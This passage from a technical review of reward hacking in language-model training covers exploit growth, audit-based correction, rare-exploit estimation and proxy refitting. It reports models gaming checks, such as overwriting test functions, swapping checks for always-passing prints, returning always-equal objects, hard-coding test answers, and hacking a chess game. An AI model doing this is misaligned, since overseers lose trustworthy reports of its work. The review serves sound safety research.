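The exploit keeps growing while people judge the outputs and repair the proxy. If this takes *D* training steps, the effective interval is T + D. With fresh labels and a refit every 10 steps, a delay of 30 steps raises the 8% in the table to 62%. With pooled labels and a refit at every step, the same delay raises 3% to 39%. Pausing training during the repair would avoid this growth but would leave computers idle.

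Exploits can take longer to fix than to detect. Deng and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) for reports that exploits and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehavior. Removing a faulty task is probably faster than fixing it, but the policy then learns nothing from that task.

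### Why the training record is not enough

As noted earlier, Moya and colleagues proved that a monitor can't determine whether exploits exist from the training record, which contains the prompts, outputs, rewards and parameter updates. Monitoring this record therefore doesn't ease the labeling bottleneck. Two further proofs apply even if the team already knows that exploits exist.

Both start by supposing that, among the outputs the checker passes, every correct one is an exploit and every exploit is correct. Swapping the labels this way doesn't change the checker's rewards, so it doesn't change the record either.

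A monitor that reads only this record must give the same verdict on an output in both cases, and that verdict is right in exactly one of them. So in at least one case, the monitor's chance of error is one half or more.

The same argument applies to any rule that adjusts training based on the record. An adjustment that makes exploits rarer in one case makes correct answers rarer in the other, so no such rule can guarantee fewer exploits without risking fewer correct answers.

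A KL penalty is a rule of this kind. If the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is *K*, the probability of an exploit can differ from its starting value by at most √(K/2). At *K* = 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points. But the penalty may also pull an improved policy back toward its old mistakes.

Moya and colleagues also tested a penalty on the size of the reward gradient in their one-step decision problems. The penalty succeeded if it reduced exploits without reducing correct answers. At the highest weight, it succeeded less than a quarter of the time with the original labels and never with the labels swapped. At a lower weight, it never succeeded with the original labels but succeeded more than half of the time with the swapped ones. Tuning the weight only changed which group of answers benefited.

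These proofs don't cover a monitor with its own knowledge of the task. A person or model that finds hard-coded answers when reading a program can rule out the swapped labels. The value of such an audit depends on the auditor's knowledge.

### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues then used audits to correct the policy directly, without refitting the checker. Their method, projected audit correction, adds four operations to each training step:

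1. Audit some of the outputs that the checker passed.
2. From the exploits found, estimate the direction in parameter space that makes exploits more likely.
3. Remove the part of that direction that would change the overall pass rate.
4. Move the parameters the opposite way, in addition to the ordinary update.

Every output that passes is either correct or an exploit. So if the correction doesn't change the pass rate, any probability it removes from exploits moves to correct answers.

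They tested this on the digit-replacement task, again with 20 rounds of GRPO. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training | Audits per run | Correct answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, all passed answers audited | 293 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

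Auditing half of the passed answers gave 93.9% correct, slightly less than auditing a quarter, so the differences between audit rates may be mostly noise. Omitting the third operation made little difference by the end, with 98.4% correct under full auditing. But it slowed learning: after five rounds, 65.6% of answers were correct, compared with 85.0% for the full method.

The experiment shows that a few dozen audits can reverse an exploit that is already common, but not that they can stop a rare one. The exploit began at 39% of all answers. At that share, with 16 answers per round and a quarter of the passed ones audited, about 80% of rounds would include at least one audited exploit. At a share of 1%, only about 4% would, and in the other rounds the method would have no examples of the exploit to learn from.

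The theory has a similar gap. With full auditing and exact gradients, Moya and colleagues prove that

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (b / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)),

where *q* is the exploit share among passed outputs, *b* is the greatest upward pressure on its log-odds, λ is the size of the correction, and κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is. If *b* is 0.1 per step and λκ is 1, the exploit share eventually stays below 2.5%. But κ must hold throughout training, and the gradient of an exploit's probability shrinks in proportion to that probability. With a fixed λ, the correction is therefore weakest while the exploit is rare, whereas leakage, the part of the growth equation that drives rare exploits, doesn't weaken in the same way.

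### Estimating an exploit's share while it is tiny

Researchers have tried to observe rare behavior without auditing thousands of ordinary outputs. One method is importance sampling. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains, it draws samples from a different distribution in which the behavior is more common, then reweights them to recover the original probability. If *y* is the opening of an output, *p*(y) its probability under the model and *g*(y) its probability under the substitute distribution, the estimate is the average of

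E · p(y)/g(y),

where *E* is 1 if the finished output uses the exploit and 0 otherwise. The average is correct in the long run as long as the substitute can produce every opening that the model can. It may still be far too low in practice if the substitute rarely produces the openings that most often lead to exploits.

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI tried this on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned the model on programming problems with deliberately flawed checkers and tested it on types of exploit missing from the training data. Each prompt contained a hint about the flaw. To get suitable openings, they trained a second copy of the model on exploit solutions without any reasoning, let it reason freely, and had the original model continue from the first few words of that reasoning.

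At the first checkpoint, five such words raised the exploit rate to 4.1%. Without them, the rate was 0.029%, and about 10,000 attempts produced just one exploit of each of two types. But reweighting didn't recover the true rates:

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit share | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
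| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

The early estimates were roughly two to five orders of magnitude too low, and some later ones were above 100%, which is impossible for a share. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured share rose. A team that used these estimates to declare a run safe would have been badly wrong.

According to EleutherAI, the estimates were too low because the borrowed openings led the model to reason about cheating from the start, while most early exploits looked accidental. A search for words such as "bypass" found no reasoning about cheating in 62.5% of the exploits at checkpoint 15 and 16.7% at checkpoint 44.

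The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed 10% of outputs. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.90 with data up to about checkpoint 5 and 1.00 up to about checkpoint 14. When another language model wrote the openings instead, the AUCs were 0.27 and 0.52.

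This was an easy test because 8 of the 10 negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. It was also small, with only 6 positive cases. An AUC of 1.00 means some alarm threshold would have separated all the positives from all the negatives, but EleutherAI didn't fix a threshold in advance. Even if it had, the rule for zero findings would allow a miss rate of up to 39% and a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning, so the method remains untested on exploits that emerge during reinforcement learning.

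A refit needs examples of an exploit more than it needs an accurate estimate of how common the exploit is, so people could label the exploits that such a search produces and add them to the proxy's training data. But EleutherAI's method routinely missed the most likely exploits, which suggests that a proxy refitted on deliberate cheating might still reward accidental cheating. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without a substitute, and repeatedly shift effort toward partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare behavior. This made estimates more efficient on safety-related tasks, but it still requires a way to recognize a promising partial output.

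### Failed attempts before successful ones

Other early signs don't require estimating a tiny probability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a precursor score that rose about 40 steps before sustained hacking, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict before training which loopholes a policy will exploit. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) found an early sign in the outputs.

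They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that tested their solutions, although the prompts never suggested it. Both models went through the same three phases in all five runs:

- **Steps 0 to 10:** The models often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked for specific results, and the models' own solutions failed them.
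- **Steps 10 to 25:** The models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **From about step 25:** The models returned to rewriting tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. This soon dominated training.

The failed attempts in the first phase earned little reward, so a team that audited only high-scoring outputs would have missed them. They were common from the first step, so even a small sample of low-scoring outputs would have included some, which is a reason to audit some failures too. In the second phase, attempts became less frequent. If the team had refitted the proxy around step 10, this drop would have looked like a success, about 15 steps before the exploit took over.

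Early attempts don't always lead to a takeover. On a mix of easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately and never reached the third phase, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did reach it. When Wu and Tang put tighter limits on how many correct answers could contribute to each update, the third phase started sooner. An alarm based only on failed attempts would probably have gone off falsely for Phi-4-mini on the easier problems. An alarm that also tracked the rate of legitimate solutions might work better, but Wu and Tang did not test the pattern as an alarm or report a false-alarm rate.

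## Experiments that refitted or patched the proxy

An early sign of an exploit is useful only if changing the proxy stops the exploit or at least delays the next one. A few studies have trained policies through several refits, or blocked a known exploit and recorded what the policy did next. A formula for predicting how much refitting should help predates most of these studies.

### The predicted gain from more refits

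Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They trained smaller proxies to imitate it and optimized a policy against each one. They measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the original policy. With the true score set to zero at the start, it followed

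R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the runs. (This β is unrelated to the earlier ones.) The score rises at first, then falls as the log term grows.

Suppose that developers divide the same total distance into *k* equal stages and fit a fresh proxy before each one. Each stage covers a distance of d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the true score. The *k* stages together give

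d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single proxy achieves. Every doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, about 0.69βd. Going from 50 stages to 100 therefore helps as much as going from one to two, but it takes 50 more refits instead of one.

The formula predicts a larger benefit if the developers can also train for longer. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the true score peaks at a total distance of k · e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance. Both the distance and the peak score are proportional to k.

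The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage, and that distances add up, so that *k* stages of length *d/k* take the policy to distance *d*. Gao and colleagues had some grounds for the second assumption, because KL divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which makes *d* roughly proportional to the number of steps. But they tested neither assumption over several refits.

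They also warn that the gain can continue only up to some maximum *k*. The fitted curve is infinitely steep at zero, so it implies unlimited improvement per unit of distance as the stages become very short, but they note that it probably doesn't hold there.

### Why a threshold exploit breaks the formula

Suppose an exploit makes up 0.1% of outputs until the proxy's reward for it crosses a threshold, and the policy then switches to it almost completely. That switch has a KL divergence of about 6.9 nats, or a distance of 2.6. A policy that fully re-optimizes in every stage makes the whole switch in a single stage, so increasing the number of stages, *k*, doesn't make the switch smaller.

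The loss of true score also occurs in that one stage. A value of β estimated from earlier stages does not predict this loss, which violates the first assumption. The distances moved in each stage also no longer add up to the policy's net distance from its starting point. If the next refit removes the exploit, the policy moves 2.6 away and 2.6 back, for a total of about 5.3, and ends where it began.

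An exploit that spreads quickly but continuously causes less trouble, though β would still be much larger in the stages when it spreads than in the others. Gao and colleagues similarly write that policies able to deliberately manipulate the proxy might bring phase changes that break their trends.

### How labels and distance limit the gain

The log *k* formula doesn't include the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. People label *M* comparisons, and the policy may move a KL divergence of *K* from the original. The expected gain in quality is then at most

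σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit.

The label limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of *N* normal draws is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Extra labels therefore have steeply diminishing returns. By this formula alone, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

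Aouad and colleagues tested this range with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A curve in √(log *M*) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak true score, far more than curves in *M* or √*M* did. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log *M* fit about equally well.

The distance limit should also apply to a refit loop, provided that *K* measures movement from the original policy, because its proof doesn't depend on how people choose the comparisons. Since *d* is √K, the gain can't exceed √2 · σd, however many refits there are. The log *k* formula exceeds this limit once each stage is shorter than e^((α − √2σ)/β), so in this model, at least, the benefit of more refits must level off by then.

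The label limit is harder to apply to refitting because its proof assumes that people choose comparisons without knowing anything about the answers' quality. In a refit loop, later comparisons come from a policy that earlier labels have already improved, a case Aouad and colleagues leave to future work. For a single fit, the formula suggests that the KL divergence *K* should grow only in proportion to the log of the number of comparisons, M. Ignoring constants, 1,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7 nats, and doubling the distance *d* would take a trillion comparisons. A team that wants to go much further therefore needs labels on the improved policy's answers to be worth more than additional labels on the original policy's answers.

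### Four rounds of refitting

Wolf and colleagues ran repeated proxy correction in an experiment. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 million or 160 million, and the reward model that stood in for human judges had 7 billion. Each configuration went through four iterations of 6,000 steps, and nearly all used eight random seeds. They measured the true score every 300 steps on 2,000 prompts that the policy hadn't trained on.

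In the first iteration, the true score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth iteration, the score stayed positive even at high divergences with every tested method for combining preference data. The gap between proxy and true scores also narrowed from one iteration to the next. However, the improvements shrank after the third iteration, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

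Training the proxy on all labels collected so far gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This fits the theoretical case for pooling, but the pooled proxy also had four times as many labels by the last iteration. Training on a single batch's worth of labels sampled from all iterations did only slightly better than training on the latest batch, so most of the advantage seems to have come from having more labels. Fresh labels helped too, since proxies trained on only the latest batch also avoided the collapse, with no more labels than the first proxy had.

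Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the proxies instead of the data. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores or their parameters did about as well as using the latest proxy. With the larger proxies, by the fourth iteration, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling the data.

The shrinking gains resemble those in the log *k* formula, where the second, third and fourth stages add 0.69βd, 0.41βd and 0.29βd. But this experiment doesn't test the formula, because in most configurations each iteration restarted from the original policy, so the refits didn't divide one long path into shorter stages.

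Wolf and colleagues' results also can't show how sudden the collapse was, because they report average scores rather than exploit shares. In addition, an exploit with a transition width of 44 steps, as estimated earlier for the favored words, could take over between two of their measurements. They note that small changes in a reward model can cause large changes in the best policy, so the conditions for guaranteed convergence generally don't hold.

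### Recovering from over-optimization

When each iteration continued from the previous policy instead of restarting from the original one, the policy over-optimized again in the second iteration, and its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled the preference data in the same way but restarted from the original policy improved with each iteration, so the method of combining data doesn't explain the failure.

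Wolf and colleagues attribute it to a loss of entropy. After prolonged optimization, the policy's answers vary so little that further training has few alternatives to reinforce. They also tried starting each iteration from a policy partway between the previous iteration's initial and final policies. Average performance improved steadily with this method, but the most over-optimized runs didn't recover, and the method didn't match a full restart.

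A better proxy alone therefore does not always repair a policy. Restarting avoids the problem, but it discards what the policy has learned and limits how much training can improve it.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

The value of a refit depends on which exploit comes next and how soon. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin predicted both from measurements made before training.

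They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems, using GRPO with another language model as the only judge. The exploits were 14 types of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". An exploit's exposure is

x = N · p · f,

where *N* is the number of answers per training step (256 here), *p* is the share of the starting policy's answers that use the exploit, and *f* is the probability that the judge accepts it. Exposure is thus the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

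The original model produced only 19 of these answers in a sample of 174,760, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data, with each exploit making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Every 10 steps, they measured the share of answers that used an exploit, were wrong and fooled the judge. They defined onset as the first measurement at which this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points, provided the next measurement was also that high.

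An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. Picking the exploit that the judge accepted most often would have correctly predicted the first one in 6 of these runs, and picking the one that the policy produced most often would have done so in 2. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two exploits, chosen so that exposure and one of these simpler measures gave different predictions. The exploit with the higher exposure took hold first in all six.

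All of the exploit onsets were on hard problems. The judges accepted only about a fifth of the answers to those problems, so GRPO gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage it gave one on easy problems.

Onset time was close to inversely proportional to exposure. For the first exploits in the main runs, the fitted relationship was

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x,

or roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure. Lyu and colleagues explain this by supposing that an exploit needs a certain number of rewards to take hold. The exploits in these runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset.

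This inverse relationship fits growth driven by hack bias alone better than logistic growth, but the evidence is weak. The absolute rank correlation with onset time was 0.84 for exposure and 0.73 for a formula based on logistic growth, a small difference with only 14 onsets. Every exploit that came first in the main runs was also present in at least 0.75% of answers at the start, so the runs provide little evidence about onset times for very rare exploits.

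### Blocking the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues then repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one exploit from the start. In two of them, the rule blocked the exploit that had originally taken hold first. A different exploit took hold instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than the first onset in the original runs. In the other two, the rule blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often. That exploit hadn't been the first to take hold in the original runs, and the one that had been first was first again.

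Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted exploit 30% of the time, barely above the 26% rate for all of the starting policy's answers, so training would have reinforced it only weakly.

Two runs are too few to estimate a typical delay. Measurements were 10 steps apart, so the experiment could not detect a delay shorter than that.

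The fitted relationship suggests what determines the delay. Once a patch removes the exploit with the highest exposure, the wait depends on the exposure of the runner-up. If the blocked exploit had an exposure of 4, it would have taken hold at about step 67. The next one would arrive as follows:

| Exposure of the next exploit | Predicted onset |
|---|---|
| 3 | step 91 |
| 2 | step 138 |
| 1 | step 281 |
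| 0.1 | about step 3,000 |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the 300 steps of the runs, but it shows why the effect of a patch can vary so much. The delays in the experiment were probably short because its design gave the policy many other exploits to use from the start. If one exploit were common and all the others were rare, the same patch could delay the next exploit by thousands of steps.

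These predictions assume the patch is in place from the beginning, but in a refit loop, the exploit with the second-highest exposure may already be spreading before the patch. If the team patched the exploit with an exposure of 4 at step 67, the one with an exposure of 3 could take hold 24 steps later. Refitting every 100 steps would then be too infrequent to catch it in time, even though the previous refit had worked perfectly.

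Starting exposures also become outdated. In three of the six runs with two added exploits, the second exploit took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300, without any patch. These second exploits had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46.

In all six runs with a later takeover, including three from the other sets, the judge accepted the new exploit more often than the one it replaced. Once one exploit fills most of a GRPO group, the average reward is close to what that exploit earns, so only an answer that the judge accepts even more often can become more common. A refit just before a takeover could correct an exploit that was about to disappear and miss its replacement. To predict the next exploit, a team would therefore need to measure exposure again on the current policy.

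### Early recognition of an exploit

Blocking an exploit before training is easier than removing one that the policy already uses. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, by Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), studies the harder case. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model against an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. A program could return an object that compares equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail it, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

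At each checkpoint, the model was shown a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it exploited the tests. Two other language models graded the replies. The precursor score is the share of solutions for which all three replies got at least 4 points out of 5.

This score passed 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as hacks in at least 25% of outputs in two consecutive evaluations, began about 40 steps later, near step 164. The size of this gap depends on the 0.35 threshold, which the researchers chose to describe these runs, not to test as an alarm on new ones.

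The score added information that the hack rate lacked. Among checkpoints with less than 5% hacking, those with a high score averaged 37% hacking 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. But a team needs examples of an exploit to compute the score, so it can't use this version to get early warning of a loophole that nobody has found.

The same runs help answer whether wider misbehavior begins with an exploit or only after the exploit has become common. The precursor score rose about 45 steps before the model began giving misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. The wider misbehavior therefore began only about five steps after sustained hacking did, which would leave almost no time for a refit in between.

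### Changing the reward during a run

At step 180, when 40% of outputs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. In three copies, they patched two of the three loopholes, leaving a different one open in each. After 60 more steps, 61% of outputs exploited the open loophole when it was the false equality, 54% when it was the configuration file and 49% when it was the early exit. All three figures are higher than the 40% rate for the three loopholes combined at the time of the patch. Hacking was already rising toward about 65%, so the patches may have reduced it somewhat, but they mostly shifted it to the open loophole.

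The model's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose only 12, 15 and 17 steps before its use of that exploit did, compared with 40 steps of warning before the first sustained hacking. To stop the model from switching to the remaining exploit, a team would have to label outputs and repair the proxy within those 12 to 17 steps.

Another copy received the score from the complete test suite, which in this experiment amounts to a perfect refit. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and eventually to 3%, but the precursor score stayed at about 0.73. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

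Beigi and colleagues link this rapid return to the model's retained knowledge of the exploits, but the leftover hacks could also explain it. Their share rose from 3% to 25% in 22 steps, an increase in log-odds of about 0.11 per step, which is close to the speed of the favored words in the planted-bias experiment. An exploit growing at an ordinary speed would therefore return this quickly from a 3% share, whatever else the model remembered.

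Removing that last 3% may be difficult. With correct rewards, the log-odds of hacking fell about ten times faster during the first 20 steps than on average over the next 60. As with audit-based correction, when an exploit is rare, few examples of it appear in training. A low exploit share after a refit therefore poorly predicts the next waiting time if a later version of the proxy could reopen the same loophole.

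The quick initial recovery contrasts with Wolf and colleagues' experiments, in which some policies never recovered. One likely reason is that at 40% hacking, most outputs were still not hacks, so the correct reward had honest solutions to reinforce. A policy that has lost nearly all of its variety produces few of them. If so, a refit is much more effective during a transition than after it. But the two studies used different models, tasks and training algorithms, and neither varied the timing of the correction.

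In the copy trained on random rewards, the precursor score fell to about 0.15 within 70 steps. This shows that the model could lose the ability, but random rewards also do not favor correct solutions.

### The missing test of the refit interval

No published experiment appears to have varied the refit interval while fixing the total amount of optimization and collecting fresh labels at every refit. Such an experiment would also need to fix the total number of labels and record the exploit share, since an average score can hide a brief period when exploits dominate.

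Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They refitted the reward model without new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons that resembled the current policy's answers. In a summarization task, they compared refits after every 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training samples. The longer intervals gave a better true score at the same KL divergence, the opposite of what one would expect if frequent refits helped.

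Ackermann and colleagues suggest that short refit intervals did worse because each refit also reset the value function, a network that estimates the expected reward and takes time to become accurate again. How fresh the proxy was probably had little to do with the result. Each refit also moved the reference point for the KL penalty to the latest policy, which weakened the penalty. In a separate comparison, moving the reference point without refitting raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and adding one refit raised it only to 68.6%.

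The new weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to keep them stable. A comparison that had become a million times as likely under the current policy would count at most about 1.4% more. Both experiments used a single random seed. They therefore provide little evidence about refits that use fresh labels.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used fresh labels from a large reward model instead of people. They compared a single fit with periodic refits after every 25,600 comparisons and with updates after every 64. Both kinds of repeated updating did much better than a single fit with the same number of labels. They state that the benefit grows as the interval shrinks, but they report the periodic method with only one interval. The method that updated after every 64 comparisons also differed in other ways.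 For example, it kept training the same policy, whereas the periodic method restarted from the original.

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, even though the proxy received new labels at every step. Adding a small positive constant to every reward signal prevented the collapse. Since this changes how the policy learns but not the proxy itself, a stale proxy was probably not the main cause. The study doesn't report exploit shares, so exploits may also have contributed.

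Outside reward modeling, *PolicyLong* (2026) fixes the total amount of training and varies how often the data are refreshed. It trains a language model to handle long texts, using the current version of the model to select the data for each stage. Going from one stage to two raised the average test score by 1.18 points. Scores kept improving up to four stages, but a fifth added nothing, which the paper attributes to the small amount of data left for each stage. With a fixed labeling budget, more proxy refits would likewise leave fewer labels for each one. The best number of refits could be quite different, though, because the model in this experiment had no flawed proxy to exploit.

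## Jumps between model generations

Developers sometimes replace the policy with a larger or differently trained model. The new model then trains against a proxy that they last fitted to a weaker model. If the new model can already use an exploit that its predecessor could not, the exploit may be common from the first training step.

When the exploit share rises quickly within a run, a shorter refit interval would provide policies with intermediate shares to label. Between model generations, there are no such policies, so a shorter interval doesn't help. Damping doesn't help either, because the shift doesn't come from a change in the proxy.

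In the convergence theory, a new model generation replaces the distribution map. Sensitivity limits how far the data move when the proxy changes, but not how far they move when the model changes and the proxy stays the same. In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 + 0.5θ and refitting settles at θ = 2. If a new generation changes the outcome to 0.2 + 0.5θ, the old proxy induces an outcome of 1.2, so it is wrong by 0.8 from the start. Successive refits then give 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, approaching a new stable point at 0.4. The jump is a single displacement, after which convergence resumes if the new map also meets the condition.

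Displacements can add up if generations arrive too quickly. Suppose each generation moves the stable point by *J* in the same direction, each refit multiplies the remaining distance by *c*, and people refit *k* times per generation. The distance just after each generation arrives then approaches J/(1 − cᵏ). With *c* = 0.9 and six refits per generation, this is about 2.1*J*, of which 1.1*J* remains when the next generation arrives.

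A jump makes an exploit easier to find. If 60% of outputs use it, a random sample of five outputs will include at least one case 99% of the time. A team that audits the new model before relying on it, and recognizes the exploit, can correct the proxy immediately.

### A threshold in simulated traffic

The claim that exploitation has capability thresholds goes back to a set of small simulations. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies against nine proxies, each with a known flaw, and measured the policies' true reward. They measured capability mainly by the number of parameters, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

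| Simulation | Proxies | True reward fell with size | Fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the policy controls a car merging onto a highway. The true objective is a short average commute, but the proxy is average speed. Small policies learned to merge while slowing the other cars only slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which can increase the proxy. Suppose nine highway cars travel at 20 meters per second and slow to 17 when a tenth car merges. The average speed of all ten is 17 if the car merges and 18 if it stays stopped.

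In the epidemic simulation, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The proxy left out the political damage from restricting people before they can see an outbreak, so the true reward dropped. In the insulin simulation, larger policies reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the total cost of treatment rose smoothly.

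Pan and colleagues varied three other kinds of capability, each in one simulation. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control of acceleration in traffic lowered the true reward while the proxy score hardly changed. More testing for infections in the epidemic simulation lowered the true reward slightly.

How sharp the falls appear depends on the spacing between model sizes. The benchmark that Pan and colleagues built from the traffic and epidemic runs has 10 to 23 policies per case, after one of the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. If that many policies were spread evenly over the size ranges, neighboring sizes would differ by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8, and a steep but continuous change could occur between them. Each policy also comes from its own training run, and the coding runs of Deng and colleagues varied considerably even with identical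 settings.

The comparison was between finished policies, so a large policy may have learned to merge first and learned the exploit of stopping the car only later in training. If so, refits during that run could still have caught the change. The threshold would then describe only how policies behave at the end of training.

Checking whether the proxy and the true reward agree on average would usually have missed the problem. In most cases the two remained strongly correlated, even for trained policies that exploited the difference between them. The only exception was the average-speed proxy in the merging task, which was negatively correlated with the true reward.

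### Stronger models and smaller gaps

More recent evidence from coding agents points the other way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features without adding requirements, so a correct program would pass both sets. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results.

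Most of that gap came from programs whose parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. A proxy that accepts this program is wrong and needs a refit, but a better programmer wouldn't make the mistake. The result therefore doesn't show that stronger models have less use for exploits that take skill.

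Deliberate exploits were rare, and the most striking one took some skill. An agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looked up answers in the table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

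The gap grew with task length. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Developers tend to give better models longer tasks, so the proxy may become less reliable even as the models improve on tasks of any fixed length.

Zhao and colleagues also tried something close to a refit, adding visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. The added tests helped when an agent could already do the work but had no incentive to do it.

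### Exploits before any training on the task

A language model can also arrive with an exploit ready. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid games into text and had models play them without training. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden one that measures what its designers wanted. Two of the models come from successive OpenAI generations:

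| Game | GPT-4.1-mini, visible / hidden | GPT-5-mini, visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 |

In Absent Supervisor, both models took a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. The newer model earned more visible and hidden reward than the older one, and the gap between the two rewards hardly changed. In Tomato Watering, where a player can make dry tomatoes look watered, the newer model earned more visible reward but slightly less hidden reward, which is closer to what the threshold claim predicts.

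The prompts didn't state the goal of any game, so some of these failures may be misunderstandings. In a boat race, telling one Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. But a related model with reasoning training scored 48 without that instruction, so the missing instruction explains only part of the failure. Misunderstandings can also produce good scores. In a game about accepting shutdown, the reasoning model scored highly because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

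Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward, and the gap widened. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. In a refit loop, the first correction may therefore need to come before the first training step.

### Rates across successive models

Running the same test on successive models gives a more direct measure of generational change. Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them. Ward recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026) that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of runs, and the later o3 did so in 88%.

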